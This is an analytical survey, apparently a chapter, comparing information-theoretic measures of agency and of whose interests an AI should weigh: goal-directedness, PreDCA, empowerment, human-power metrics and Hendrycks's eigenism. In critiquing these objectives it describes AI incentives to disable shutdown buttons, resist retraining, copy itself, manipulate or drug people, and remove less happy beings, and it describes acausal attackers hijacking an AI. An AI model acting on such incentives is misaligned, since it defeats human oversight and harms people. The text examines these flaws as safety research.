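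Where to draw the system's boundary is also a choice. Suppose an agent must have a boundary, originate its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to reach that goal. If the boundary includes only a thermostat's switch, the sensor outside it causes every action. If the boundary also includes the sensor, the thermostat originates its own actions. If it includes the householder who sets the dial as well, the goal belongs to the household.

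MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and they point out that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Scoring a language model against the text it produces would therefore be uninformative. This dependence on the variables is acceptable when an engineer compares two versions of a program in one fixed test, but an AI deciding which beings in the world matter cannot rely on MEG unless people first tell it which variables to use.

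*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal criterion instead. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a lift so that the "up" button sends it down, passengers soon press the other button. Levine's rewired thermostat, which cools a cold room further, does not adapt. The brick on the heater switch also fails the test, even though it scored 480 bits.

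A sleeping person also fails the test unless it allows time for them to wake up. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the algorithm that Kenton and colleagues derive from the criterion requires the analyst to label some variables as "mechanisms", which determine how the other variables behave. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent only when the diagram includes these labelled variables, although the diagrams with and without them represent the same situation.

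MEG avoids the labels but has the opposite weakness. It scores behaviour only in the circumstances that occur, so two nearly identical strategies can get very different scores if one early move leads them to different parts of the maze. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by calculating MEG under interventions.

### Measures without a goal

One way to avoid choosing a class of goals is to leave goals out. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, measure how tightly a system's situation, S, and action, A, are tied to the next situation, S′. They call the result bi-predictability:

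P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

P cannot exceed 1/2 in any non-quantum system. It averaged about 0.48 in simulations of a double pendulum, which takes no actions, and about 0.33 for trained AI agents controlling a simulated running robot. Hafez and colleagues attribute the gap to agency, since the freedom to act makes a system less predictable. In their view, a system has agency if its situation does not fully determine its actions, its actions affect what happens next, and predicting forwards and predicting backwards are not equally hard.

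P works well as a fault alarm. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the robot in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. Monitoring P and related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while monitoring the robot's reward detected 44%. The typical warning from P and the related quantities also came more than four times sooner.

The measure does not identify agents, though. If a coin toss determines whether a lamp is switched or left alone, S, A and S′ each have 1 bit of entropy, and S and A together determine S′. The lamp's P is therefore 1/3, the same as the trained robot's, and the lamp meets all three conditions for agency. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position fails the first condition. A random bit that never changes once set has the maximum P of 1/2, so an AI that maximized P would have reason to stop everything from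 changing.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) still uses goals, but compares every system's goals with a single ideal. Its measure of agency is based on the distance between the reward a system appears to pursue and that of a perfect agent driven by curiosity and by empowerment, the influence of its actions on its own future. Kapelko admits that the formal grounds for this definition of the ideal are rather weak. The measure would also give a low agency rating to contented people who want neither novelty nor more control.

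### Goals as codes

Description length offers another way to handle the choice of goals. Wentworth, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, shows that pursuing any goal is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a particular code. Suppose the world has finitely many possible states, and u(x) is the value that an agent places on state x. Define a model, M, that gives each state the probability

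P(x | M) = 2^(u(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best code for M uses −log₂ P(x | M) bits for state x, which equals log₂ Z − u(x), so better states have shorter descriptions. Maximizing average value therefore means minimizing average description length. For example, let M give a finished house a probability of 1/2 and each of 512 piles of lumber a probability of 1/1,024. Describing the house takes 1 bit and describing a pile takes 10, so building the house saves 9 bits.

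The average length is H(X) + D_KL(world ‖ M). The first term is how unpredictable the world is, and the second is how far the world's probabilities are from those of M. If the agent cannot change the first term, it can reduce the average length only by making the world more like M.

Kolmogorov complexity uses one general code for everything, whereas Wentworth's code depends on the goal. The equivalence therefore holds for any goal, good or terrible, and excludes nothing. For example, a frozen disk fits a code that gives its own contents the shortest description. To rule out such cases, a measure has to penalize the length of the goal itself.

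### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, combines this charge with a measure of how hard it would be to do as well by luck. If G is a program and U a goal,

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as G on U].

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. If one random policy in a million does at least as well as the program G on the goal U, then g(G|U) is about 20 bits. G's agency with respect to U is g(G|U) − K(U), where subtracting K(U) penalizes goals that take many bits to specify. G most probably has the goal for which this difference is largest.

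*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) illustrates the penalty with Alice, who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a varied basket. "Pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her behaviour, but "pick red things" is simpler and so more likely.

The penalty works only if the random policies come from a suitable distribution. Suppose a music box plays a tune of 1,000 two-way choices ten times. If all sequences of notes are equally likely, one random policy in 2^10,000 plays the same thing, so g is 10,000 bits. Specifying the goal "play exactly this" takes only about 1,000 bits, so the music box has about 9,000 bits of agency. If policies with shorter programs are more likely, a random policy plays the same thing with a probability of roughly 2^−1,000, and the music box's agency falls to about zero.

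Favouring short programs can create the opposite error, low scores for some very agentic programs. An update to Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, says this may happen with a more recent measure called ADAM, because explicit optimization algorithms are simple. A short program that searches for the best action could be extremely capable, but it may score low because a random draw that favours short programs would produce such a program fairly often.

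### PreDCA

Kosoy's plan for using this measure is Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, or PreDCA, later renamed Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would find the people who created it, work out what they want, and do it. The plan assumes a world model that describes the universe from outside, with the AI as one part among many, and that includes hypotheses about what programs output as well as about physics. To find out whether a program is running somewhere, the AI considers whether the world would look different if the program's output were different. According to Soto, the AI then takes three steps:

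1. **Precursor detection.** It lists every agent that could have prevented it from existing. This includes the person who switched it on, but perhaps also that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded long ago.
2. **Classification.** It decides which of these are its users. It might require that a user's actions can affect it very quickly, as those of someone in the same room can, and that the user fits a rough model of human thinking.
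3. **Assistance.** It infers the users' goals from what they did before it existed, and pursues those goals, weighted in some way if there are several users.

The cut-off in the third step is the main safeguard. An AI cannot make its users easier to satisfy by changing their past behaviour, and it has no reward button to seize. Someone who is asleep when the AI starts still has a lifetime of past actions, so PreDCA handles sleeping people better than MEG does. Tegmark's objection to maximizing a physical quantity does not apply, because PreDCA uses agency only to identify users.

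The plan therefore serves a few people rather than protecting everyone who matters. Children born after the AI starts cannot be its precursors, so they count only if the users care about them. An infant already alive has done little from which to infer a goal. Inferring an adult's goal is doubtful too. A smoker who keeps trying to quit has mostly smoked, so wanting cigarettes is a simple explanation of their behaviour, which counts against Soto's suggestion that simpler goals will tend to leave out a person's biases.

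Soto's follow-up, *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, raises more technical objections. One is that the test for running programs detects too much, because it finds any program whose output the world contains information about, even if that program isn't running. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a mathematical system is consistent and another for a proof that it is not. Their outputs are linked, because at most one can succeed. If only the first is running, a different output for the second would still imply a different world, so the AI would conclude that both are running.

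Another objection is that the theory lets the AI place only positive value on running a program, so it would always prefer more programs to be running. Such an AI could not treat the agony of a simulated person as a reason to stop the simulation. The theory also gives no definite number of copies of a program, so it cannot settle the case of the two duplicates. Kosoy has philosophical arguments for accepting this, but the users may believe that copies matter, and the AI would then have to pursue a goal that its theory cannot properly express.

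The most unusual danger is what Kosoy calls acausal attackers, hypothetical agents that simulate the AI's whole world. Because the AI prefers simple hypotheses, it may find "I am inside this simulation" more probable than the true, very complicated history of the universe. It would then regard whoever runs the simulation as its precursor and might serve them instead of any human.

Classification is supposed to exclude such agents, but according to the critique, a model of human thinking would probably not be enough, because an attacker could resemble a human as closely as necessary. To add physical traits, such as a body, the designers would need a reliable way to translate between their concepts and the AI's own model of physics, the problem that de Blanc's corridor example illustrates. The AI must also search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and the critique's objection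 is that there is no reason to expect removing the dangerous ones to be easier than finding a safe program for the AI.

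## Empowerment: protecting people's influence over their own future

PreDCA has to infer what its users want before it can help them, and people's past behaviour may not reliably show this. An AI could avoid having to infer it by protecting people's ability to get whatever they might turn out to want. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of that ability, called empowerment, in 2005. They meant it as a drive for artificial agents with no particular task. Later researchers applied it to humans, so that a machine would protect or increase the empowerment of the people around it.

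### Counting the places an agent can reach

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can transmit to its own later situation:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_n | s).

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of n actions, S_n is the state after them, and p(a) is a probability distribution over such sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) replaces S_n with the agent's sensor readings at that time, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count.

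Suppose an agent on a large open grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. One step can end in five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, leaving three outcomes and 1.58 bits. Three steps in the open can end in 25 cells, which gives 4.64 bits. If a blizzard blows the agent to a random cell whatever it does, its empowerment is 0.

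The maximum matters because many sequences of moves lead to the same place. An agent that picks each of its three moves at random is more likely to end near its starting point than far from it, so its actions transmit only 4.25 bits. To transmit the maximum of 4.64 bits, it has to choose its sequences so that all 25 cells are equally likely. An agent with a purpose doesn't behave this way, and it doesn't have to, because the maximum describes what the agent could do.

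Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action and needs computationally intensive sampling in every round. Many researchers therefore skip the maximum and measure the information in the actions that someone actually takes, or would take at random. Myers and colleagues call this effective empowerment. A woman who always walks east transmits 0 bits, because her actions never vary, so an AI that increased people's effective empowerment would favor indecision. An AI that increased maximum-entropy goal-directedness would have the opposite bias and favor obsession.

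The empowerment value also depends on the analyst's choices. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents one of these choices as a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. On the grid, three steps give 2.81 bits if the sensor records only the column, and 6.97 bits if it records the whole path instead of the last cell.

The choice of horizon can reverse which of two people has more empowerment. Suppose one person is in the middle of a locked room five cells by five, and another is in the corner of an endless field. After five steps, the person in the room can be in any of 25 cells and the person in the field in any of 21, so an AI that looked five steps ahead would prefer people to be in the room. After six steps, the person in the field can be in any of 28 cells, while the person in the room is still limited to 25.

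### Causal entropic forces

Tegmark's list of candidate goals includes one related to empowerment. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) describes a force that pushes a system towards states from which its possible future paths are most varied. The force is T∇S, where S is the entropy of the paths the system could take up to some time horizon, ∇S points in the direction in which S grows fastest, and T sets the strength. In the paper's simulations, a particle under this force moved to the centre of its box, and a cart balanced a pole upright even though balancing was not specified as a goal.

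Path entropy measures variety from any source, whereas empowerment measures only the variety the agent controls. The agent in the blizzard has no empowerment, even though its next position has maximum entropy. An AI that maximized people's path entropy could move them around at random, without giving them any control over where they went.

No known physical force behaves like this one. The simulations had to calculate the possible futures before applying the push, so they show what a planner with this objective would do, but give no reason to think that natural systems follow it. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, writing in *The New Yorker* in 2013, also objected to the idea as a theory of intelligence. An ape offered a grape or a cucumber takes the grape instead of waiting forever to keep both options open. People deliberately give up options when they marry, and we don't consider this unintelligent.

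The second objection applies to empowerment too. People acquire options partly in order to use them up.

### Machines that empower people

Salge and Polani proposed empowerment in 2017 as a replacement for Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to understand words such as "harm". Their robot keeps three quantities high: the human's empowerment, its own, and the influence of the human's actions on the robot. These replace the laws on protecting people, self-preservation and obedience, respectively. The robot can calculate them without understanding language, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each when they conflict.

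Jacob Cannell went further in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Empowerment is (Almost) All We Need*. Staying alive, gathering resources and learning help achieve almost any long-term goal. Cannell therefore argues that an AI which maximized humanity's long-term empowerment would do nearly everything that an AI with our exact values would do, without having to learn those values. The "almost" in the title is an exception for things that people enjoy for their own sake.

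That exception may cover most of what matters. Power is worth having because people eventually use it, for example to raise a child, keep a garden or go to sea for a year, and an AI that ranked power above its uses would advise against all of these. It would also stop the parent from entering the burning house, since death ends all influence. Cannell's argument works best for an AI that protects people's power until they decide how to use it, and badly for one that keeps maximizing that power after they have decided.

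Researchers have tested a more modest version of this idea in assistance algorithms. Du and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for the diversity of final states a person could reach, and Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a similar count of another agent's choices. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on future states. None of these assistants infers what the person is trying to do.

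In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They reason that a programmer writing boilerplate has little influence, because the next line is easy to predict. In their view, the assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. For each training example, they cut a finished program at a random point and found the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stayed above a threshold. They then trained the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation. The training data covered 4,138 programming problems and contained no human ratings.

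In a test on 554 problems, another language model played the programmer. With the smallest assistant, the method's success rate was more than twice that of the strongest alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained or forced to make short suggestions, so brevity alone does not explain the result.

In a double-blind study, 18 people tried the trained assistant and an untrained version limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion, and 78% preferred the trained one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it largely because it interrupted them less.

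The result is good for coding assistants but is weak evidence about empowerment. The method uses the unpredictability of the next piece of text, which is only an upper limit on how much a programmer's choices affect the finished program, and it never estimates that influence itself. Someone hitting keys at random would be extremely unpredictable even if their typing had little effect on the finished program.

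### Nine bits of nothing

A large number of options may include none that anybody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with an example in which a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot chooses between two interfaces. The first blocks every goal but offers seven switches, of which the person can flip one or none at each step, giving 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal at any of the three steps, or not at all, giving 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

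A robot that maximizes empowerment picks the useless switchboard over the useful interface. It makes the same choice if we count final states instead of histories, because the switches can end in 64 patterns (6 bits) while the interface has five outcomes (2.32 bits). More switches or more time widen the gap without limit. The example is artificial, but real environments contain far more things that a person could alter than things a person cares about. An AI could give someone confined to a cell precise control over the colour of every tile in it.

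Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study goal revelation, which is how much an observer can learn from the course of events about which goal the person was pursuing. This measure fails in a different way. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and a working interface delivers the chosen one 90% of the time and neither the rest of the time. If someone swaps the wires so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, the person never succeeds, but revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment is also unchanged. The person could notice the swap and learn the new controls, but both measures would be the same whether or not they did.

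If a person can reliably attain many different goals, events must reveal a good deal about which goal they chose, and their actions must have at least that much influence on events. But high influence doesn't guarantee that events reveal much about the person's chosen goal, or that the person can reliably attain many goals.

In 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation 57.8% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken this to a coin flip, but that understates the result, because chance would produce a match only 2% of the time. However, they had made every possible outcome a goal and connected every control correctly, which removed both of the failures they had just proved.

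They also give overseers something to measure. An overseer can use records of past interactions to calculate how often people got what they wanted, and how often the same events would have satisfied a goal picked at random. If there are eight goals and people succeed 90% of the time, compared with one time in eight by chance, the interactions carry at least 2.25 bits of information about people's goals. The calculation needs honest labels of what each person wanted. A system that consistently thwarted people could also get a positive score, so the overseer must check that the success rate is above chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the measure only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measure.

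### Counting goals instead of options

The measure at the secure end of this chain comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They define a person's power by the goals the person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms:

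I_h = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ.

C(g) is the probability that person h would attain goal g if they pursued it, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ, which must be greater than 1, gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. With the preferred value of ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, is worth 0.

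This answers the objections about switches and wires, because switch patterns that are nobody's goal add nothing to C, and swapped wires reduce C to zero for a person who does not adapt. The formula also allows for human error, whereas empowerment assumes a perfect controller. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once before acting. By the formula, this raises the discounted chance of the intended result from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking twice would lower it slightly.

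A robot with this objective also limits the number of choices it offers. For a person whose choices have precision β, the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19. Heitzig and Potham present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but in their model, someone choosing from those 19 options picks the one they want only 53% of the time. For ζ = 2, this success rate stays near one half however precise the person's choices are, because the robot keeps adding options until the added mistakes cancel the benefit of more choice. A higher ζ would make the menu shorter and mistakes rarer.

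The experimental evidence is thin. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated human. A locked door blocked the human's way. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The test did not involve the rules for sharing power among several people.

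The result depends heavily on how the goals are listed. A goal that someone has split into a hundred variants counts a hundred times, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this invites mistakes and manipulation. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. This prevents tampering with the list, but it also makes every pattern on the switchboard a goal, so the robot prefers the switchboard again. Someone therefore still has to specify, at least roughly, what is worth wanting, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

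### Better controllers

An AI can also raise these scores by changing the person. Plain empowerment over n steps cannot exceed n log₂ k, where k is the number of actions available at each step. The agent on the grid has five actions, so its limit over three steps is 6.97 bits. An implant that added 1,000 actions would raise that limit to almost 30 bits. An AI that maximized empowerment would therefore have a reason to install the implant whether or not the person wanted it.

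Heitzig and Potham's measure does not remove this incentive. Someone who makes fewer mistakes attains more goals, and Heitzig and Potham note in their 2025 paper that the robot will favour situations in which people choose more precisely. It could achieve this through good teaching and enough sleep, or equally through drugs that suppress doubt, since the score has no term for whether people remain who they were. The robot might also deceive people about one another. If everyone would cooperate only because they falsely believed that others would, and cooperation lets them attain more goals, spreading that belief raises the robot's score. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs of this kind.

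How the robot handles being switched off is more troubling. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people have one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and the robot can disable either. It usually disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help. In one numerical example, people have 100 bits of power with the robot and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the pause button working only if it expects people to press it less than about one time in eleven. This threshold falls as people depend more on the robot. Heitzig and Potham list self-protection among the desirable incentives, but it is desirable only if the robot's model of human power is right, and people are most likely to press the button when they think that model is wrong.

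As a partial remedy for dependence, they propose that the robot plan as though it might break down, or even turn against people, at any moment. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it. This remedy also bears on the case of the AI that automates the economy and then lets the machines decay.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

The assistants described so far each served one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. In five-by-five grids, an assistant moved boxes to help a user while the bystander pursued their own goals. One version of the assistant increased the user's effective empowerment, and the other helped the user reach a particular goal. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment by trying each possible first move, moving everyone at random for two more steps, and measuring how well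 the first move predicted where the person ended up.

A bystander counted as disempowered if the trained assistant left them with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, out of 100 for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant raises the user's empowerment | Assistant pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
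| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In others the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no use for that corner. Leaving the box alone counts as harm when the assistant is compared with one that moves at random, since random moves would sometimes have freed the bystander, but not when it is compared with one that does nothing.

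Empowerment did less damage than goal pursuit in every row, though the differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The striking difference in the last row may depend on a simplifying assumption. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander to stop them getting in the way, and that the empowering assistant had no reason to do so because its calculations assumed that the bystander moved at random. An empowering assistant with a better model of the bystander might have a reason to freeze them too.

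The obvious fix is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts, chosen because an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander there. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is fair, and weighting both people equally is only one option.

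Heitzig and Potham choose a rule that favours the weak:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h).

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, so taking away someone's last yes-or-no choice can't be offset by any gain to one other person who already has a choice, but it can be offset by gains to two such people. For example, if three people have 1 bit of power each, the robot can improve the score by taking away one person's bit and giving the other two enough extra power. In a world of eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33 to rule out this trade for any number of beneficiaries, and the AI would then attend to almost nobody except the least powerful.

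The rule behaves worse when the number of people changes. Each person adds a positive term to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower score. With ξ = 1, two people with 10 bits each give a score of 9, while one such person alone gives 10. If one of the two dies and the AI removes that person from the list, the score rises from 9 to 10. If the dead person stays on the list with 0 bits, the score falls from 9 to roughly 0, so the AI has a strong reason to prevent the death. Births always lower the score at first, and the birth of a helpless infant lowers it most.

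Problems of population ethics, and of who counts as human, arise with as few as two people, although Heitzig and Potham expect them to arise "in very large contexts". Empowerment cannot settle whose empowerment an AI should protect, because the formula applies to anything with actions and a later state. A sleeping person has almost no empowerment over the next minute, while a program that can set a million bits of memory as it likes has a million bits of empowerment.

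## Eigenism: weighting concern by shared information

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed eigenism in June 2026. The theory holds that an AI should care about each being's wellbeing in proportion to how much of the AI's identity that being carries. It treats identity as a pattern of memories, values, relationships and history, which may be spread over several machines and people. Hendrycks also applies the theory to humans, and hopes it will give AIs a self-interested reason to protect them.

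### Dividing the credit

An agent with pattern u ranks outcomes by the total

S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the wellbeing of being i and c(i) is its connectedness to the pattern. Connectedness is

c(i) = φ(i) / H(u).

H(u) is the entropy of the pattern, and φ(i) is the being's Shapley share of the mutual information between the pattern and its carriers. If the carriers are placed in some order, each one adds a number of bits about the pattern to what those ahead of it already supply. The being's Shapley share is the number of bits it adds, averaged over all possible orders.

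The calculation is much simpler if the pattern consists of independent pieces, and each carrier either has a piece in full or lacks it. The carriers of each piece then split the credit for it equally:

c(i) = (1 / H(u)) × Σ h(k) / n(k).

The sum runs over the pieces that i holds, h(k) is the size of piece k in bits, and n(k) is the number of beings that hold it. Suppose a pattern has ten one-bit pieces. Four beings each hold the same eight pieces, and one of them, Ana, also holds the other two, which no one else holds. Ana gets 8/4 + 2 = 4 bits of credit, so her connectedness is 0.4. The others get 2 bits each, so their connectedness is 0.2.

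Hendrycks intends connectedness to come in degrees and to depend more on private history than on what millions of people have in common. It fades as information is lost, so the distant future counts for less without a separate discount rate. The shares of everyone now alive add up to 1, however many copies there are. A being that cannot feel anything gets 0, which excludes the frozen random disk and the flame. A sleeping person keeps their memories and therefore their share, so eigenism handles sleep better than empowerment does.

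Splitting the credit, which Hendrycks calls the Shapley variant of eigenism, is optional, but he relies on it for the theory's main conclusions about copies and large populations.

### Copies, forks and updates

If an AI makes 999 identical copies of itself, each of the thousand has a connectedness of 0.001. If they all have a wellbeing of 0.8, the total is 0.8. Deleting 999 of them leaves one with a connectedness of 1, and the total is still 0.8, which is why Hendrycks compares deleting copies to closing browser tabs. Deleting the last one reduces the total to 0. The formula includes a rule for dividing credit among copies, which yun dong's measure lacks. Doubrovinski's interventions might show that the thousand copies are separate individuals, but that would not change the total.

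Copies become less connected as their experiences diverge. Suppose two copies start with the same 10 bits, and each then acquires 10 bits of its own. Each copy's pattern now has 20 bits. The other copy holds 10 of them and gets half the credit for those 10, so its connectedness is 0.25. Once each has acquired 90 bits of its own, connectedness falls to 0.05.

An update can count as growth or as death, depending on how much of the AI's pattern it preserves. Suppose an AI with a wellbeing of 0.6 can accept an update that would raise it to 0.8. If the update preserves 90% of the pattern, the total rises to 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) and the AI should accept. If it preserves half, the total falls to 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8) and the AI should refuse. This is awkward for developers, because an AI with dangerous values may need retraining that replaces much of its pattern.

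An eigenist AI would also have a reason to copy itself. A second copy adds nothing to the total today, but it is a backup. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of destruction this year, one copy gives the pattern a 90% chance of surviving and two give it 99%.

### Making people part of the AI

Hendrycks argues that an AI controlled only by rules and monitoring has no reason to stay loyal once it can escape them. Parents care for infants who could never force them to, which Hendrycks attributes to the child being part of the parent's extended self. "Identity engineering" would create a similar bond by letting an AI build a long private history with a particular person. If the AI's pattern exists partly in that person, the AI should protect the person as it protects itself.

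On this view, a single model that treats hundreds of millions of users alike is dangerous because it has almost no connection to any of them. Hendrycks therefore regards personalization and privacy as safety features. Privacy matters because a shared history stops being distinctive if the developer trains it into a model that everyone uses. Hendrycks also expects AIs with ties to different people to unite against any attack on humanity, since it would harm many of those people at once.

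The formula supports this far less than it seems to, because anything the AI and the person both remember is a duplicate. Suppose a fifth of an AI's pattern is its history with one person, and both remember all of it. The person's connectedness is 0.1, and the total is 0.9 times the AI's wellbeing plus 0.1 times the person's. If the person dies, the AI still has a record of every conversation, so its connectedness rises to 1. The total falls only if the person was happier than the AI.

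Hendrycks gives the example of a spouse who holds years of private history that exists nowhere else. Such a person would be harder to replace, but an AI can record everything that passes between it and its user. The AI might still miss the user, which would lower its own wellbeing, but Hendrycks criticizes egoism for explaining a parent's concern in the same way, by the parent's future grief.

### Removing those who fare badly

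The dead user is one case of a general problem. As long as none of the pattern is lost, the shares add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of wellbeing, and removing anyone below the average raises it. Suppose two beings with wellbeing 1 and 0.2 carry the same pattern. The total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Deleting the less happy being raises it to 1, even though that being's life was worth living.

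Holding unique information gives only partial protection. If Ana's wellbeing is 0.2 and the other three each have a wellbeing of 1, the total is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68. Killing Ana destroys her two unique bits, but the others inherit her credit for the information they shared with her, and the total rises to 0.8. In general, let q be the part of a being's connectedness that comes from information nobody else has, s the remainder, and v the average wellbeing of those who would inherit the credit. Removing the being raises the total whenever its wellbeing is below v × s / (s + q), which is 0.5 for Ana.

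Hendrycks derives the same effect in the opposite direction and presents it as a strength. The Repugnant Conclusion, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Suppose a community has N members with high wellbeing, and M strangers with low wellbeing join it. They share only generic information with the community, such as common biology and language, which amounts to I bits. The total changes by about

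M / (N + M) × I / H(u) × (w_low − w_high),

which is negative, so eigenism advises against adding them. But if they are already there, removing them raises the total by the same amount.

The most detailed published criticism, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, compares this to average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average wellbeing. If everyone has a wellbeing of −10, adding an equal number of people at −8 counts as an improvement, provided they carry the same information. A million copies of a man being tortured would count as no worse than one. According to the essay, killing ten billion happy people without replacing them could also be neutral, if they have copies elsewhere or their share passes to people who are better off.

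Several parts of Hendrycks's paper could serve as replies, but none of them works:

- **The harm of death.** Hendrycks measures this by comparing the future totals with and without the death. After the less happy duplicate is gone, the total is higher at every later moment, so the comparison also favours deletion.
- **Priority for the worst off.** An optional version of the theory passes wellbeing through a curve that makes gains to the badly off count for more. This gives an AI more reason to help them, but getting rid of them still raises the average.
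- **Irreplaceability.** Another option sets the shape of the curve by how hard each being is to replace. Redundant beings get no protection from it, and Hendrycks accepts that a system may sacrifice them. For an irreplaceable person, the curve can be ln(w), which falls to minus infinity as wellbeing approaches 0, the value assigned to death. Hendrycks likens this to an absolute right. But to allow for negative wellbeing, the full version uses ln(w + 1), which is 0 at death, so the infinite penalty disappears.
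- **Reputation.** Other AIs may distrust one that discards weak partners, and future communities may refuse to preserve it. Hendrycks concedes that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent on its own. It would matter least to an AI that could hide what it did or no longer needed anyone's trust.

Counting every carrier in full, instead of splitting the credit among them, would make deleting the less happy duplicate a loss, as it should be. But a trillion copies of an AI would then count a trillion times, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. Splitting the credit lets Hendrycks avoid that conclusion, but it also creates the incentive to remove unhappy people.

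In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Hendrycks again recommends eigenism as an alternative to the utilitarianism he considers common at AI companies. He warns that a utilitarian might let happier AIs replace humanity, and argues that this would not follow from eigenism. That may be true for an official acting for a human community, because the new AIs would barely carry that community's pattern. But an AI applying eigenism to its own pattern could conclude the opposite, particularly if it was happier than the people around it.

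### What is left for strangers

Hendrycks estimates connectedness for a typical human from time spent together, conversations, shared projects and general cultural or biological overlap. The table shows some of these estimates.

| Being | Connectedness of each | All together |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Companion AI, if sentient | 0.070 | 0.070 |
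| Best friend | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 300 million strangers of the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0022 |
| 7.8 billion foreign strangers | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0049 |

By these figures, a person should weigh their own wellbeing about 916 billion times as heavily as a foreign stranger's. (The critical essay gives 360 billion, which does not match the table.) A commenter in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* notes that the dog counts for about three-quarters as much as all the foreign strangers combined. If wellbeing runs from 0 to 1, an increase of just over 0.012 in the person's own wellbeing would outweigh a fall from 1 to 0 for every stranger on Earth.

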